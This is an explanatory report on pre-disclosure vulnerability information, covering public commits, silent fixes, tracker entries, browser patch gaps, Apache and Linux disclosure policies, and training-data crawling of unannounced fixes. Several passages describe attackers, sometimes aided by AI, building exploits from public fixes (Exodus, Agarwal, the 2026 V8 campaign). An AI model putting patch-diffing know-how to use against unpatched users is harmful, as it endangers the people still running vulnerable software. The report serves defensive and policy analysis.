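# Pre-disclosure vulnerability information in public commits, patches and bug trackers

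## What counts as pre-disclosure vulnerability information?

Pre-disclosure vulnerability information is public code or text that reveals a security flaw in software before anyone has officially announced it, or before the fix has reached the people who run the software. It usually comes from open-source projects, where anyone can read the code, every change to it, and most of the discussion of bugs. This openness lets outsiders find and correct mistakes, but it also means that a project can hardly fix a security flaw without showing the fix to everyone, including attackers.

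The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to harm a product's confidentiality, integrity or availability, for instance by reading private data, altering it or disabling the product. A bug that no one can exploit this way is not a vulnerability. An exploit is code or input that uses a vulnerability to do such harm. A proof of concept shows only that someone can trigger the flaw, often by making the program crash.

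### One flaw, from report to repair

Suppose a small team maintains libpicto, an invented library that other programs use to open image files. One such program is a photo app whose maker copied libpicto's code into it. Libpicto is upstream, the project where people write the code. The photo app is downstream, so it receives libpicto's fixes later, when its maker copies them.

On 2 March a researcher discovers that a damaged image file can make libpicto corrupt memory. She reports this in the project's bug tracker, its database of faults, and marks the entry as private so that only she and three maintainers can read it. For now the flaw is a zero-day, meaning its maintainers do not know of it or have not fixed it. The four agree on an embargo, a period in which those who know of the flaw keep it private while the maintainers prepare a fix.

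Custom and bargaining decide how long an embargo lasts. The Open Source Security Foundation's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* lists defaults including at most 14 days on the mailing list that Linux distributors share, 45 days at the American coordination centre CERT/CC, and 90 days at Google. The longer periods have begun to shrink. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the AI company's own window from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, for reports from 1 January 2027 onwards. The company's reason is that when one AI model can find a bug, another is increasingly likely to find it too, so nobody can count on the bug staying secret for months.

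The libpicto fix becomes public on 20 March, when a maintainer commits it. A commit is one recorded change to a code repository, stored with its author, date, message and changed lines (the diff). This one adds four lines, and its message, "Check row length before copying", does not mention security. From then on, anyone can read the commit, and the private tracker entry no longer protects very much, because a skilled reader can work out from the added check what went wrong without it. Users are not yet any safer, because the fix exists only as source code.

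On 3 April the team publishes version 4.2, the first installable release that contains the fix. People who update that day get the fix without knowing what it fixes. An attacker can now compare versions 4.1 and 4.2 to find what changed. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) call this "patch diffing" in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* and point out that it works on compiled programs as well as on source code.

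Disclosure, the official announcement, comes on 7 April, when the team publishes an advisory that names the affected versions, urges users to update and gives the flaw's CVE number, its identifier in the public catalogue Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. (OpenSSF advises publishing the release and advisory on the same day; this example puts four days between them only to distinguish the two events.) The tracker entry may stay private longer. Chromium, the project behind Google's Chrome browser, normally makes an entry public 14 weeks after developers mark the bug as fixed, according to its procedure, *Life of a Security Issue*.

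Some users then install version 4.2 at once, others wait until May, and a few never install it. As CERT/CC points out, each installation has its own state, so a fix spreads gradually. From 20 March until the last vulnerable copy disappears, the libpicto flaw is an n-day, meaning that its fix or description is public while some users remain exposed.

The photo app's maker ships its own update on 15 June, 87 days after the fix became public. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming public and reaching users. Many people count it from the official release, but Willis (2025), writing for Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, drew attention to an earlier delay, the "upstream patch gap", when the upstream project has a fix that downstream makers have not yet built into their products. The app's users may not get a separate announcement. Under the CVE Program's *CNA Rules v4.1.0*,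 products that are vulnerable because they share the same code also share one CVE number, so somebody at the app's maker has to notice libpicto's advisory and remember that the app contains libpicto.

*Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) describes a case from August 2026 in which a fix was public before any release or advisory existed. Madhavapeddy received a private report of a flaw in cohttp, a web library he helps maintain, and posted the proposed fix publicly so that more people could review it. In his experience, such a review takes a few days, with a release within a week or two. About ten minutes after he posted the fix, his own website began to receive requests that matched the flaw. He took this as a sign that automated watchers follow public repositories, but the timing doesn't prove that someone had read the fix, because scanners try that family of requests on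 web servers all the time.

### Three kinds of revealing material

Between 20 March and 3 April, the libpicto commit is an example of a fix that has been published but not yet shipped. The project intends to release the fix and announce the flaw, but attackers can read the fix for two weeks before users can install it. Google Project Zero (2019) regards a public source code patch as "usually equivalent to a public disclosure", even when nothing marks the change as relevant to security. This judgment is about skilled readers with a reason to look, and Project Zero's team analyses such patches for a living.

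A silent fix is a commit that repairs a vulnerability but is not labelled as a security fix and has no advisory at the time. The same four lines would have been a silent fix if the libpicto team had never published its advisory of 7 April. The update may be available to everyone, but users have not been given the security reason to install it. A company that applies only security updates promptly will leave this one for later, and a downstream maker who copies only security fixes will not copy it at all.

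Tracker entries readable before a fix exists are different because they consist mainly of text: a description of the fault, and perhaps a file that triggers it or a developer's guess at the cause. If the researcher had filed her report of 2 March as an ordinary public bug, anyone could have read it for 18 days while no fix was available, and users could not have protected themselves by updating.

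These examples involve three conditions that the everyday term "unpatched vulnerability" doesn't distinguish. A flaw is undisclosed until someone officially announces it, and unfixed until a repair exists in the source code. A fix is not yet installed on a particular machine while that machine still runs the old code. A machine can't have a fix installed before the fix exists, but other combinations are possible. A flaw can be fixed but undisclosed, or disclosed but unfixed, and a machine can lack a fix that has existed for months. This table sets out the usual combinations.

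| Situation | Officially disclosed? | Fix in the source code? | Fix on users' machines? | What an outsider can read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private report under embargo | No | No | No | Nothing |
| Tracker entry readable before a fix | No | No | No | A description of the flaw |
| Fix published but not yet shipped | Usually not | Yes | No | The diff |
| Silent fix, after a release | No, perhaps never | Yes | On some | The diff and both versions |
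| Ordinary n-day, after the advisory | Yes | Yes | On some | Everything |
| Disclosure at a missed deadline | Yes | Often not | No | A full report |

The case in the last row is uncommon but does occur. Project Zero gives developers 90 days to fix a flaw, then publishes its report whether or not it has been fixed. By July 2025, it had disclosed 95 of 2,131 vulnerabilities without a patch available to users. The popular labels fit readable tracker entries only loosely, since a publicly described flaw that nobody has fixed is both a zero-day, because no fix exists, and an n-day, because its description is public.

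Formal models of the vulnerability life cycle make similar distinctions. CERT/CC's *Events in a Vulnerability Lifecycle* has separate events for when the vendor learns of the flaw, a fix is ready, the public learns of the flaw, and the fix is deployed. It also allows for silent fixes that reach users before the public knows of any flaw. However, it has no separate event for a fix becoming publicly visible, which is the event that matters most here. "Fix ready" covers a fix on a maintainer's laptop as well as one in a public repository, although outsiders can see only the second.

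In *Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures* (2024), a fix preceded disclosure for 268 of 312 vulnerabilities, about 86%, and disclosure preceded the fix for 19. The count is rough because some of the 268 may be same-day pairs whose order is unknown. In the paper's worked example, a flaw in the mail server Apache James, the fix and the announcement fall on the same day, and the fix has a timestamp of exactly midnight, which appears to be a date recorded without an hour. However, that fix is a packaged release, and the commit behind a release is normally older. Better dates are scarce. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) describes an earlier framework that names nine dates in the life of a vulnerability, from its introduction to the installed solution, and whose designers observed that vendors and coordinators seldom publish them.

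A CVE number is not evidence of a fix, because the CVE Program tells the organisations that assign the numbers to do so whether or not a fix is available. The program also forbids them to number flaws that nobody plans to disclose, and many fixes have no number.

### From public code to training data

Developers train large language models on large amounts of text and code, much of it crawled (collected automatically) from the web and from code-hosting sites such as GitHub. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese developer Qwen, lists source code in 370 programming languages, web pages from the public archive Common Crawl, and pull requests, which are proposed changes posted for review. The team turned each pull request into a training example containing a description of the problem (taken from the linked tracker entry where there was one), the code before the change,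 and the change itself. For a security fix, such an example would contain the report, the vulnerable code and the repair. Collecting this material needs no special access. For *SWE-rebench V2* (2026), a set of programming tasks, researchers copied whole repositories and extracted the changes from their histories, yielding about 580,000 candidate tasks from 21,000 repositories. Crawl time is when a developer collects the material, and the knowledge cutoff is the date after which a model's training data contains little or nothing. According to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), stated cutoffs reach June 2026 for Anthropic's current models, while several Chinese developers state none. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's real cutoff can be a few months later than the stated one, and that the release date is the only firm upper limit. In *FinCutBench*, Li,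 Wan and colleagues (2026) test for the cutoff directly by asking 9,000 questions about financial facts, sorted by the month each became public, and looking for the months in which a model's accuracy falls.

Between collection and training, developers use programs called filters to decide which documents to keep. To remove knowledge relevant to biological weapons, *Deep Ignorance* (2025) used a list of telltale terms to flag documents and a trained classifier to review them for removal. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts such curation of training data among the effective ways to limit what a model knows about cyberattacks, but describes experiments with it as expensive and error-prone. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) adds that filters are hard to get right for dual-use information, which helps both defenders and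 attackers. Security fixes are a clear example of such information. Published accounts of routine filtering mention more ordinary targets. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists duplicates, personal data and sexually explicit content, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms for future work.

All of these filters look for something that a person can describe in advance. They can find documents about pathogens by their vocabulary, and duplicates by comparing them with other documents. The libpicto commit, however, contains four lines of bounds checking and a dull message, much like thousands of harmless commits made on the same day. The question for the rest of this report is whether a developer can recognise such material and leave it out of a training set before anyone has disclosed the vulnerability.

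Time helps with part of the problem. If a crawler copies libpicto's repository on 25 March, nothing public connects the commit with a vulnerability. The advisory does so two weeks later, and a developer who has waited can look it up. Models are also released some time after their data is collected. Qwen's corpus ran to 30 September 2025 and its report came out some five months later, in March 2026. By then, a flaw with libpicto's dates would have been public, and even the photo app would have had its update. Delay doesn't help with a silent fix, because no advisory will follow. A tracker entry about an unrepaired flaw can also be as dangerous when the model is released as it was when the entry was crawled.

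## Why do browser fixes become public before users receive them?

Browser fixes become public early because Chromium and Firefox developers work in the open and do much of their testing after a change is merged into the shared code. A fix must be merged before other developers can build on it and before people running test versions can find out whether it breaks anything. Other users receive the fix after that testing ends.

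### How a Chromium fix reaches users

Chromium's developers keep their newest code on the main branch. Every few weeks they copy it to a release branch, which becomes one numbered version of Chrome and takes only selected changes from then on. They therefore have to add a security fix to both the main branch, so that future versions contain it, and the release branch of the version people are using now.

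Under Chromium's procedure, a developer writes the fix and a regression test, which is code that tries to trigger the old fault to confirm that it no longer occurs. After a colleague reviews them, both join the public code on the main branch. The developer marks the bug as fixed, and the security team decides whether the fix needs backporting (copying to older branches). If so, the developer copies the commit to the release branches the team chooses, and the next update built from each branch delivers it. The team assigns a CVE number and mentions the flaw in the release notes only when the fix ships to users of the stable version, the one most people run.

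A fix that nobody backports ships with the next major version, which can take weeks. For example, Chrome 153 split from main on 17 August 2026 and was due to reach stable users on 8 September (Mason and Ravichandran, 2026, *Get features faster with Chrome's two-week release cycle*). A fix that landed just before the split would wait 22 days, while one that landed a day too late would go into Chrome 154 and wait five weeks. Under the previous release schedule, the waits would have been 29 days and eight weeks.

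Anyone can read a fix before most users receive it. Google's *An update on Chrome security updates* (2023) defends this arrangement because users of Canary and Beta, Chrome's test versions, receive fixes early and sometimes report crashes or incompatibilities before the fix goes to everybody. Google concedes in the same post that attackers can study the fixes too. Fixes for V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, are exposed even earlier because they appear in V8's own public repository before Chromium takes them in.

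### Exploits built from V8's public fixes

In April 2019 Exodus Intelligence, a company that sells analyses of recently fixed flaws, showed that this head start was long enough to build an exploit. *A window of opportunity* (2019) describes how an Exodus researcher reading V8's change log noticed a commit whose message named the faulty function. The bug's tracker entry was private, but the commit included a regression test that triggered the flaw. Exodus used the fix and the test to build an exploit that ran on Chrome 73, the latest stable version on 3 April.

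An attacker using the exploit would have needed a second flaw to escape Chrome's sandbox, which restricts what code from web pages can do to the rest of the computer. Exodus had a commercial reason to advertise the danger, but it published the exploit code, so others could check that it worked. The company did the same with another V8 fix in September 2019.

A month later, *Q3 2019 Summary from Chrome Security* (Whalley, 2019) reported that the median patch gap had been about 33 days in Chrome 76. Google's security team had cut it to about 19 days by backporting more fixes and always issuing a security update halfway between major versions. Whalley called this "still too long". *Q4 2019 Summary from Chrome Security* (Whalley, 2020) reported a median of 15 days in Chrome 78, after Google had begun issuing security updates every two weeks.

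Google's later figures differ slightly. Google (2022) reported that the gap fell from 35 days to an average of 18, and its 2023 post reported a fall from 35 to around 15. Part of the difference is probably that some figures are medians and others are averages, but the gap roughly halved in all of them. None of the figures include the time users take to install an update after it ships.

A two-week gap between a public fix and its release still gave an attacker enough time to build an exploit. On 12 April 2021, Rajvardhan Agarwal published an exploit for a V8 flaw that two other researchers had used the week before to win $100,000 at the hacking contest Pwn2Own. They had given the details only to Google's security team, but Agarwal explained in The Record's *Security researcher drops Chrome and Edge exploit on Twitter* that he found the fix among V8's public commits and recreated the exploit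 from it. Google updated Chrome the day after he published it.

On 14 April someone else posted an exploit for a different V8 flaw. According to The Record's *Another Chrome and Edge exploit published online* (2021), developers had fixed the flaw in V8 but had not yet brought the fix into Chromium or Chrome. The Record believed, but could not confirm, that the poster had also worked from V8's change log. Like the Exodus exploit, both of these exploits needed a sandbox escape to endanger ordinary Chrome users.

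Google moved to weekly security updates in August 2023 and expected fixes to arrive 3.5 days sooner on average. A finished fix waits an average of a week for the next update when updates come every two weeks, and half a week when they come weekly. About eight of the earlier 15 days must therefore have gone to something other than waiting for an update, such as testing and backporting, which more frequent updates don't shorten.

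| Chrome version | New major version every | Security updates to the stable version | Google's figure for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76 (2019) | 6 weeks | When a critical flaw required one | 33 days (median) |
| 77 (2019) | 6 weeks | One halfway between versions | 19 days (median) |
| 78 (2019) | 6 weeks | Every 2 weeks | 15 days (median) |
| From 2021 | 4 weeks | Every 2 weeks | 15 to 18 days (average) |
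| 116 (August 2023) | 4 weeks | Every week | 3.5 days shorter (expected) |
| 153 (September 2026) | 2 weeks | Every week, with a twice-weekly pilot | Not given |

### Why the gap still mattered in 2026

Chrome 149 and 150 together fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 major versions combined, according to TechRepublic's *Google Tests Twice-Weekly Chrome Security Updates as AI Finds More Vulnerabilities* (2026). Google attributes the increase to AI tools that it and outside researchers use to find flaws. Google's *Stronger with every update* (30 July 2026) announced a trial of two security updates a week and put the time to assess, fix, test and release at one to two days. At that speed, the Chrome team wrote, users' delay in restarting their browsers becomes a significant part of the risk.

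Some fixes now ship soon after they become public. Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026), the notice for the 6 October release, lists 247 security fixes. Researchers reported one of the critical flaws on 30 September, so its fix can't have been public for more than six days before it shipped.

Other fixes take longer to reach users, and that August attackers exploited one such delay. V8's developers committed a fix on 7 August, but stable Chrome did not receive it until 3 September, 27 days later. From 28 August, an espionage group aligned with the Chinese state was using the flaw against American organisations. Proofpoint, the security company that discovered the campaign, reports in *Once in a BlueMoon* that three more groups adopted the same set of exploits within days. The set also included a second V8 flaw with a public but unshipped fix, and a flaw in older versions of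 Windows that let the attackers escape the browser's sandbox.

Proofpoint thinks the exploit developer probably worked from the public fixes, but its evidence is circumstantial. The timing fits, and the attackers seem to have been in a hurry, since they paired exploits for fully updated browsers with one that worked only on old Windows systems. The developer could instead have already known about the flaws and rushed to use them before the update. Proofpoint also saw signs, though no proof, that the developer had used AI. In The Record's *Multiple Chinese hacking groups seen using identical Chrome zero-day exploit*, Proofpoint researcher Mark Kelly said that a four-week gap had historically been "pretty reasonable", because attackers rarely turned a patch into a working attack in that time.

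Weekly security updates had been running for three years, so it is not obvious why this fix took so long. But a weekly update can include only fixes that someone has backported. Without a backport, this one would have shipped with Chrome 153 on 8 September. It arrived five days earlier, in an update to Chrome 152. Google's figure of one to two days may well be right for a typical urgent fix, but an attacker can look through all the public fixes and pick one that is late. A crawler would also have collected this fix on any day between 7 August and 3 September, while every up-to-date copy of stable Chrome was still vulnerable.

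### How much should a commit reveal?

Developers can decide how much to say about a fix that must be public for days or weeks. Chromium generally favours openness. Under its rules, the description of a change should be as complete as possible and "does not need to hide" that the change fixes a security issue. The regression test should normally land with the fix, although a developer may hold it back if a short JavaScript sample is enough to trigger the flaw. That exception could cover many flaws in V8, because V8 is Chromium's JavaScript engine.

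Chromium's procedure gives no reason for preferring full descriptions, but they help reviewers judge a fix and let makers of other products see that they need to copy it. A test stops a later change from reintroducing the flaw unnoticed. Both can also help someone write an exploit. In the Exodus case, the commit message helped the researcher choose the commit, and the test helped with building the exploit.

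Mozilla, which makes Firefox, long took the opposite approach. Developers needed approval from a small security team before they could land a fix for any flaw rated high or critical, or not yet rated. In a 2022 reminder to colleagues, Tom Ritter, one of the two main approvers, explained that this made it harder for attackers to use fixes that had not shipped. The team also timed its approvals. In his example cycle, it began approving fixes on 30 May, stopped on 15 June and started again on 27 June. A fix that landed during the pause would have missed the coming release and been public for most of another cycle before reaching users.

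Mozilla has since dropped most of this. Its *Security Bug Approval Process* now says that disguising patches used to be effective, but that AI tools can analyse most fixes on their own, work out what causes the flaw and how to trigger it, and often produce a proof of concept. Mozilla therefore relies mainly on shipping fixes quickly, and has cut back the approval step so that it doesn't slow developers down. Developers now need approval only for flaws that would let a compromised web-page process escape the sandbox by attacking the browser's main process. Even these flaws don't need approval if they are recent and have only been in the nightly test version.

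The document doesn't date the change. A companion guide, Mozilla's *Fixing Security Bugs*, uses 30 November 2026 as a sample reminder date, which suggests it was revised this year. The guide has also relaxed its rule against landing a test with its fix, and developers should now separate the two only when the flaw is unusually hard to deduce from the patch or to trigger. In those cases, the test stays out of the public code until the fixed version of Firefox has been available for four weeks.

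Commit messages and code comments still must not mention security, and the full explanation belongs in the private tracker entry. Mozilla asks developers to test fixes on their own machines where possible, because anyone can see what they send to its shared test servers. If they have to use those servers, it asks them to mix the fix with unrelated work or disguise it as something else, such as a performance improvement.

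These instructions are less useful if, as Mozilla believes, AI can recognise most disguised fixes. They may still be worth following, because an attacker who can't search for words like "overflow" has to analyse many more commits to find the few that matter. But that protection weakens as analysis gets easier, and Mozilla no longer seems willing to delay a fix to preserve it.

### Products that contain Chromium

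Google decides when Chrome ships a fix, but other products that contain Chromium's code need their own updates, which Google does not control. These products include the browsers Microsoft Edge, Brave, Vivaldi and Opera, as well as many desktop applications built with Electron, a framework that packages a copy of Chromium with each application.

V8's developers had fixed the Pwn2Own flaw by the week before Agarwal published his exploit on 12 April 2021. Chrome received the fix on 13 April and Edge on 14 April, so Edge users were exposed to a public, working exploit for a day longer than Chrome users. A company with a smaller browser team than Microsoft's might well take longer. The main V8 flaw in the August 2026 attacks affected Edge, Brave and Vivaldi as well as Chrome, according to WASOC's *Chromium V8 Type Confusion* (2026), a warning from the Western Australian government's security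 centre.

Embedded copies of Chromium can also be more dangerous than browsers. Agarwal told The Record that services running Chromium inside other software often have the sandbox switched off. An exploit that needs a separate sandbox escape to complete an attack on Chrome could be enough on its own against one of these services.

Google offers companies that embed Chromium a slower release, Extended Stable, because they need time to prepare each update. It gets a new major version every eight weeks. But in September 2026, *Fresher features, faster fixes* (Mason and Ravichandran, 2026) recommended the two-week release to companies and embedders as the most secure choice, and suggested Extended Stable only for those who can't keep up.

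Chrome is also a downstream product. It uses more than 2,300 outside components, including related projects such as V8, and ships about 1,700 of them to users in some form. Google used to rely largely on vulnerability databases to learn which components needed a fix, but now considers this too slow. In 2026 it began moving all of them to automatic updates, so that Chrome gets the newest version of a component even if nobody has announced a flaw in the old one. These updates include silent fixes but can also introduce new faults, so Google plans to run safety checks.

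In July 2025, Google Project Zero began a trial of a different approach to the upstream patch gap. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team announces the vendor or project that received the report, the affected product, the date of the report and the date the 90-day deadline ends. It gives no technical details. The announcement is meant to alert downstream makers so they can ask the upstream project about the flaw. They still have to find the right commit themselves, and attackers can read the same announcement and watch the same repository.

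### Faster releases or private fixes?

Most browser makers have chosen to release updates more often. Mason and Ravichandran name Microsoft, Mozilla and Brave as also adopting shorter cycles. Sneddon (2026) reported in *Firefox is getting updates twice as fast from September* that Firefox would move from monthly releases to one every two weeks in September 2026. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) confirm in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that the faster schedule is in force. It may not be permanent, as Mozilla's Sylvestre Ledru called it an "experiment" for now in TechSpot's *Firefox is switching to a faster release schedule* (2026).

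Faster releases leave less time for testing. Chrome 153 spent 20 days in public beta under the new calendar, compared with the 27 it would have had under the old one. Google says each version now contains fewer changes, so faults should be easier to trace. Many large organisations test browser updates against their own systems before letting staff install them, and two security updates a week would leave little time for that.

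Faster releases also don't help a user who leaves the browser open for a month. Google is working on what it calls dynamic patching, which would replace parts of Chrome while it runs. Since version 150, Chrome on Macs has restarted itself to install a waiting update when no windows are open.

Adam Barth and colleagues, who studied Firefox's security patches, argued in 2011 for keeping fixes private until release day instead. Mozilla's approvers can already shorten the public period by telling a developer to wait until close to the release date, or to prepare the fix for every supported branch and land it as near to shipping as possible. Some of that period remains because the fix still has to join the public code before Mozilla builds the release.

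A fully private process would need a second, hidden copy of the code, with its own reviewers and test machines. Developers would have to keep every hidden fix compatible with the public code as it changed, and there could be hundreds of these fixes at once at the rate of Chrome's October release. Outside contributors could not review the fixes. Test users could not report problems before release, and getting those reports is one of Google's main reasons for working in the open. Patch diffing would still reveal the fixes on release day.

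If Google hid V8's fixes until Chrome shipped, the makers of other Chromium browsers, such as Edge and Brave, would first see them at the same time as attackers. Google could share the fixes with these companies in advance, but an embargo gets harder to keep as more people join it, and the thousands of small teams that use Electron could hardly all take part.

The benefit of hiding a fix would also vary widely. If a fix ships within two days, hiding it gains two days at most. The V8 fix of 7 August 2026 would have stayed hidden for almost four weeks, which might have kept the attackers from using it as a starting point. But people running Chrome's test versions, who can receive such fixes well before everyone else, would also have had to wait for it.

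## Why are some security fixes never announced?

Browser makers usually keep quiet about a fix for days or weeks, then mention it in their release notes. Other projects can stay silent for years, and some fixes never get an advisory. Sometimes this is policy, but often the maintainers don't realise that a bug is a vulnerability, or nobody finds time to write the announcement.

Some bug reports look routine at first and later turn out to affect security. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (Sridharkumar, Al Hajj Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of CVE-2020-10064, a flaw in Zephyr, an open-source operating system for small connected devices. Someone reported it on GitHub on 5 May 2020. The maintainers gave it medium priority, and on 7 May they committed a fix and closed the report. The flaw did not appear in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD),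 which republishes CVE entries with extra details, until 25 May 2021. For the 383 days in between, anyone could read the fix, but a company building devices on Zephyr could not learn from the NVD that it mattered.

### Apache's rule of silence

The Apache Software Foundation, which hosts the Apache web server and many other projects, requires its developers to wait until a fix is released before announcing a vulnerability. Under *ASF Project Security for Committers*, a project team first agrees on a fix on its private mailing list. It then commits the fix without any reference to security, publishes a release that contains it, and announces the vulnerability with the release or afterwards.

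The Apache Software Foundation recommends reviewing security fixes in public as usual but obscuring their security impact, ideally by combining the fix with a general cleanup. If a scanning tool would find the flaw easily, readers will guess that the change concerns security, but developers can still let them think it is only a precaution. A team can also hold the patch back until shortly before the release, though the Foundation advises some care because observers may notice such a late commit. It generally discourages working entirely in private and doubts that this makes users much safer.

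Apache Software Foundation policy requires an advisory for every vulnerability in released code, even a minor one, but the commit message that obscured the fix's purpose may stay unchanged. Projects that use Subversion, an older version control system, add the CVE number to the commit's log entry afterwards. Projects that use Git are told not to, because editing a published commit causes too many problems. Someone who copies a Git repository years later still gets the obscured message and needs the advisory to find out what the commit was for.

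Some Apache developers dislike the rule. In August 2020 Joe Orton, who works on the web server, complained that it made developers lie about their changes, even for trivial flaws, and that the lies stayed in the Git history. He also said that users of mod_h2, a component with its own releases on GitHub, could sometimes install a fix months before the web server's next release, but the component's developer couldn't tell them why they should. Orton wanted to obscure only critical fixes and name the CVE in commits for the rest. The Foundation's current rule makes no exception for less serious flaws.

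### Linux and the view that "bugs are bugs"

Linux developers have a different reason for not announcing security fixes. Linus Torvalds, who created the kernel (the core of the operating system) and still leads its development, thinks security bugs should be treated like other bugs and that hiding them only makes them harder to deal with. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* gives a practical argument against hiding them: a small closed group can test less and is more likely to overlook a legitimate use that its fix would break.

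Kernel developers do allow embargoes, but only short ones. Once they have a sound fix, they prefer to release it immediately. The reporter or an affected company can ask them to wait up to 7 days, or 14 in exceptional cases, but only to allow time for testing and coordinating large rollouts. This period starts when the fix is ready. If the bug is already public, they release the fix at once.

Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux kernel developer, explained in *Precise disclosure contents for copyfail* (2026) that the kernel security team's role ends when a fix enters Linus Torvalds's copy of the code, and that the team makes no announcements to anyone. The team does not assign or require CVE numbers.

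A separate group of volunteers assigns CVE numbers. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *CVEs*, it normally does so only after a fix has reached a stable version of the kernel, though anyone can ask for a number sooner. Greg KH puts the usual delay at about a month after the fix appears in a public release. The volunteers copy each description straight from the commit message because there are too many fixes for them to write their own. Almost any kernel bug might be exploitable, and developers often can't tell when they fix it, so the group assigns a number to every bug fix it identifies. It misses some, and advises users to assume that some changes without a number matter too.

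Some kernel fixes are never announced. But there are also so many kernel announcements that a busy administrator can easily miss an important one, which can have much the same effect as no announcement.

### Copy Fail and the argument over silence

This happened in April 2026 with a flaw called Copy Fail, CVE-2026-31431. According to UCLA's *Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026), the kernel security team received the report on 23 March, the fix became public on 1 April, the flaw got its CVE number on 22 April, and its discoverers disclosed it on 29 April, four weeks after the fix. Within a day, anyone could download working code that gave an ordinary user full control of a machine. Most Linux distributions (packaged versions of Linux, such as Ubuntu) released since 2017 were vulnerable.

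Distributors could have looked up the CVE entry during the last week, but it would not have helped them much. Its text, copied from the commit message, described an older way of handling data as having no benefit and the change as removing some complexity, with no mention of an attacker. On 25 April, the CVE team gave the flaw a severity score of 7.8 out of 10. Solar Designer (2026), in *CVE-2026-31431*, counted 168 kernel flaws that the team scored that day, all between 7.1 and 9.8.

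Solar Designer, who helps run Linux distributors' shared private mailing list, asked the kernel developers for about a week's warning when they know a flaw will attract a lot of attention. Greg KH refused. He said the kernel team is not allowed to notify anyone ahead of time, because it would then have to tell everyone about everything, and that this is the only policy legal and government agencies have accepted. He added that the CVE team had no idea an exploit was coming.

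He advises users to install every stable release. This position is consistent, because someone who takes all the fixes doesn't need to know which ones concern security. If developers can't tell which bugs are exploitable, labels could mislead users into skipping unlabelled fixes that matter. Attackers could also use labels to choose which of the kernel's many commits to read first.

Many distributors don't follow the stable releases. They keep an older kernel and copy selected fixes into it, and bland commit messages give them little help in choosing. The kernel developers know this and think the distributors should change. In the meantime, people who run those older kernels bear the risk, and most of them had no part in choosing either policy.

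The case for leaving a security fix unannounced depends largely on whether attackers need it to be labeled as one to recognize it. In *linux-distros list policy and Linux kernel*, Cascardo (2022) pointed out that whether a public fix reveals a vulnerability depends on whether "the public" means customers or attackers. If attackers can easily find such fixes, leaving them unannounced mainly keeps the information from users.

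Private warnings work when people use them. Openwall, which hosts the distributors' list, recorded 139 reports to it in 2026 up to October, with a median embargo of 6.7 days. In March 2026 the security company Qualys acknowledged that the list had helped distributors test patches and prepare updates in advance. But it said it would stop using the list for kernel flaws because the list's policies differed so much from those of the kernel security team. On the distributors' list, for instance, the embargo starts with the first message, whether or not a fix exists. Kernel developers urge reporters in their documentation not to contact the list until the maintainers have accepted a fix, and Greg KH would prefer that reporters not contact it at all.

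### New rules for flaws found with AI

In spring 2026, Linux kernel developers received many reports from people who had used AI to look for bugs. Willy Tarreau, who helps handle these reports, drafted new instructions for people reporting bugs. Linus Torvalds replied that he wanted to go further and treat any security bug found with ordinary AI tools as public, arguing that such a bug is by definition not secret.

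Tarreau (2026), in *Documentation*, thought this was "only 99.9% true", because a researcher might put so much work into guiding the tool that nobody else would find the same bug. But the team had recently received as many as three reports of one flaw within two days, and he doubted that most reporters had done anything exceptional.

The kernel's documentation now follows Torvalds's position. Anyone who used AI to identify a bug must treat it as public, even if they have reason to believe that nobody else knows of it. They should not publish the code that triggers the bug, but maintainers can ask for it privately. Another participant in the *Documentation* discussion objected that even if anyone could find a bug, few people have, and a public report draws attention to it. The objection seems right for a flaw that only one person has found. If three people report a flaw within two days, however,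 an embargo would probably protect very little, and would delay the fix.

Maintainers of other software are considering the same change. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes the developer Jeremy Stanley, who was tempted to assume that others can easily find any flaw found with a language model, and to stop handling such flaws under embargo. Coopersmith thought the developers of the kernel and of BIND, Unbound and PowerDNS, which look up internet addresses, seemed to agree.

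This means outsiders may now be able to read a report of a kernel flaw found with AI before any fix exists, but it doesn't make an advisory any more likely.

### Maintainers who misjudge a bug or lack time

Most projects lack procedures like Apache's. To find out why disclosure takes so long, Sridharkumar and colleagues read the public discussions of 94 vulnerabilities with long delays and assigned each one or more causes. In 27 cases, the maintainers had given the report low priority, worked on other things, or doubted that it was a vulnerability. In 16, the project was inactive, and in two, the maintainers lacked the expertise. One of those two involved Etherpad, a shared text editor, where a maintainer wrote that he was "not clever enough to resolve this" and asked for help. The fix took 17 months, and disclosure took another 13.

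Lack of time is a plausible reason for missing advisories, but there is little direct evidence for it. The researchers found only four cases in which a shortage of people or other resources caused a delay, and they describe these as delays in finishing the fix. In one, a developer proposed a fix for python-tuf, a tool for securing software updates, on 4 June 2019. The project manager asked whether an intern could add the missing tests, and the team merged the finished fix on 7 October. Disclosure followed 338 days later, and no one in the discussion explained why.

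In 65 of the 94 vulnerabilities (69%), the database entry came late although a fix was already public, and the researchers found no discussion of the delay. (The paper's figure of 47% is a share of all the causes assigned.) Some of these fixes were probably silent on purpose, while others may have been waiting for paperwork. In one case developers committed a fix in September 2015, and the database entry appeared in July 2019 with a link to the commit and no explanation.

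### How long does the silence last?

For the 94 vulnerabilities, the median time to a fix was 9 days and the median time to public disclosure was 619 days. The gap between fix and disclosure averaged 962 days for 21 flaws whose original report the researchers couldn't find, and 756 days (median 599) for another six that developers had fixed before anyone reported them.

These figures greatly overstate the usual delay because the study sampled only long delays. It began with 257,435 CVEs and kept the 42,267 that linked to GitHub. Of these, 20,951 had a report, commit or proposed change that was older than the NVD entry. The study drew its 94 cases from the 3,228 where that gap was at least a year.

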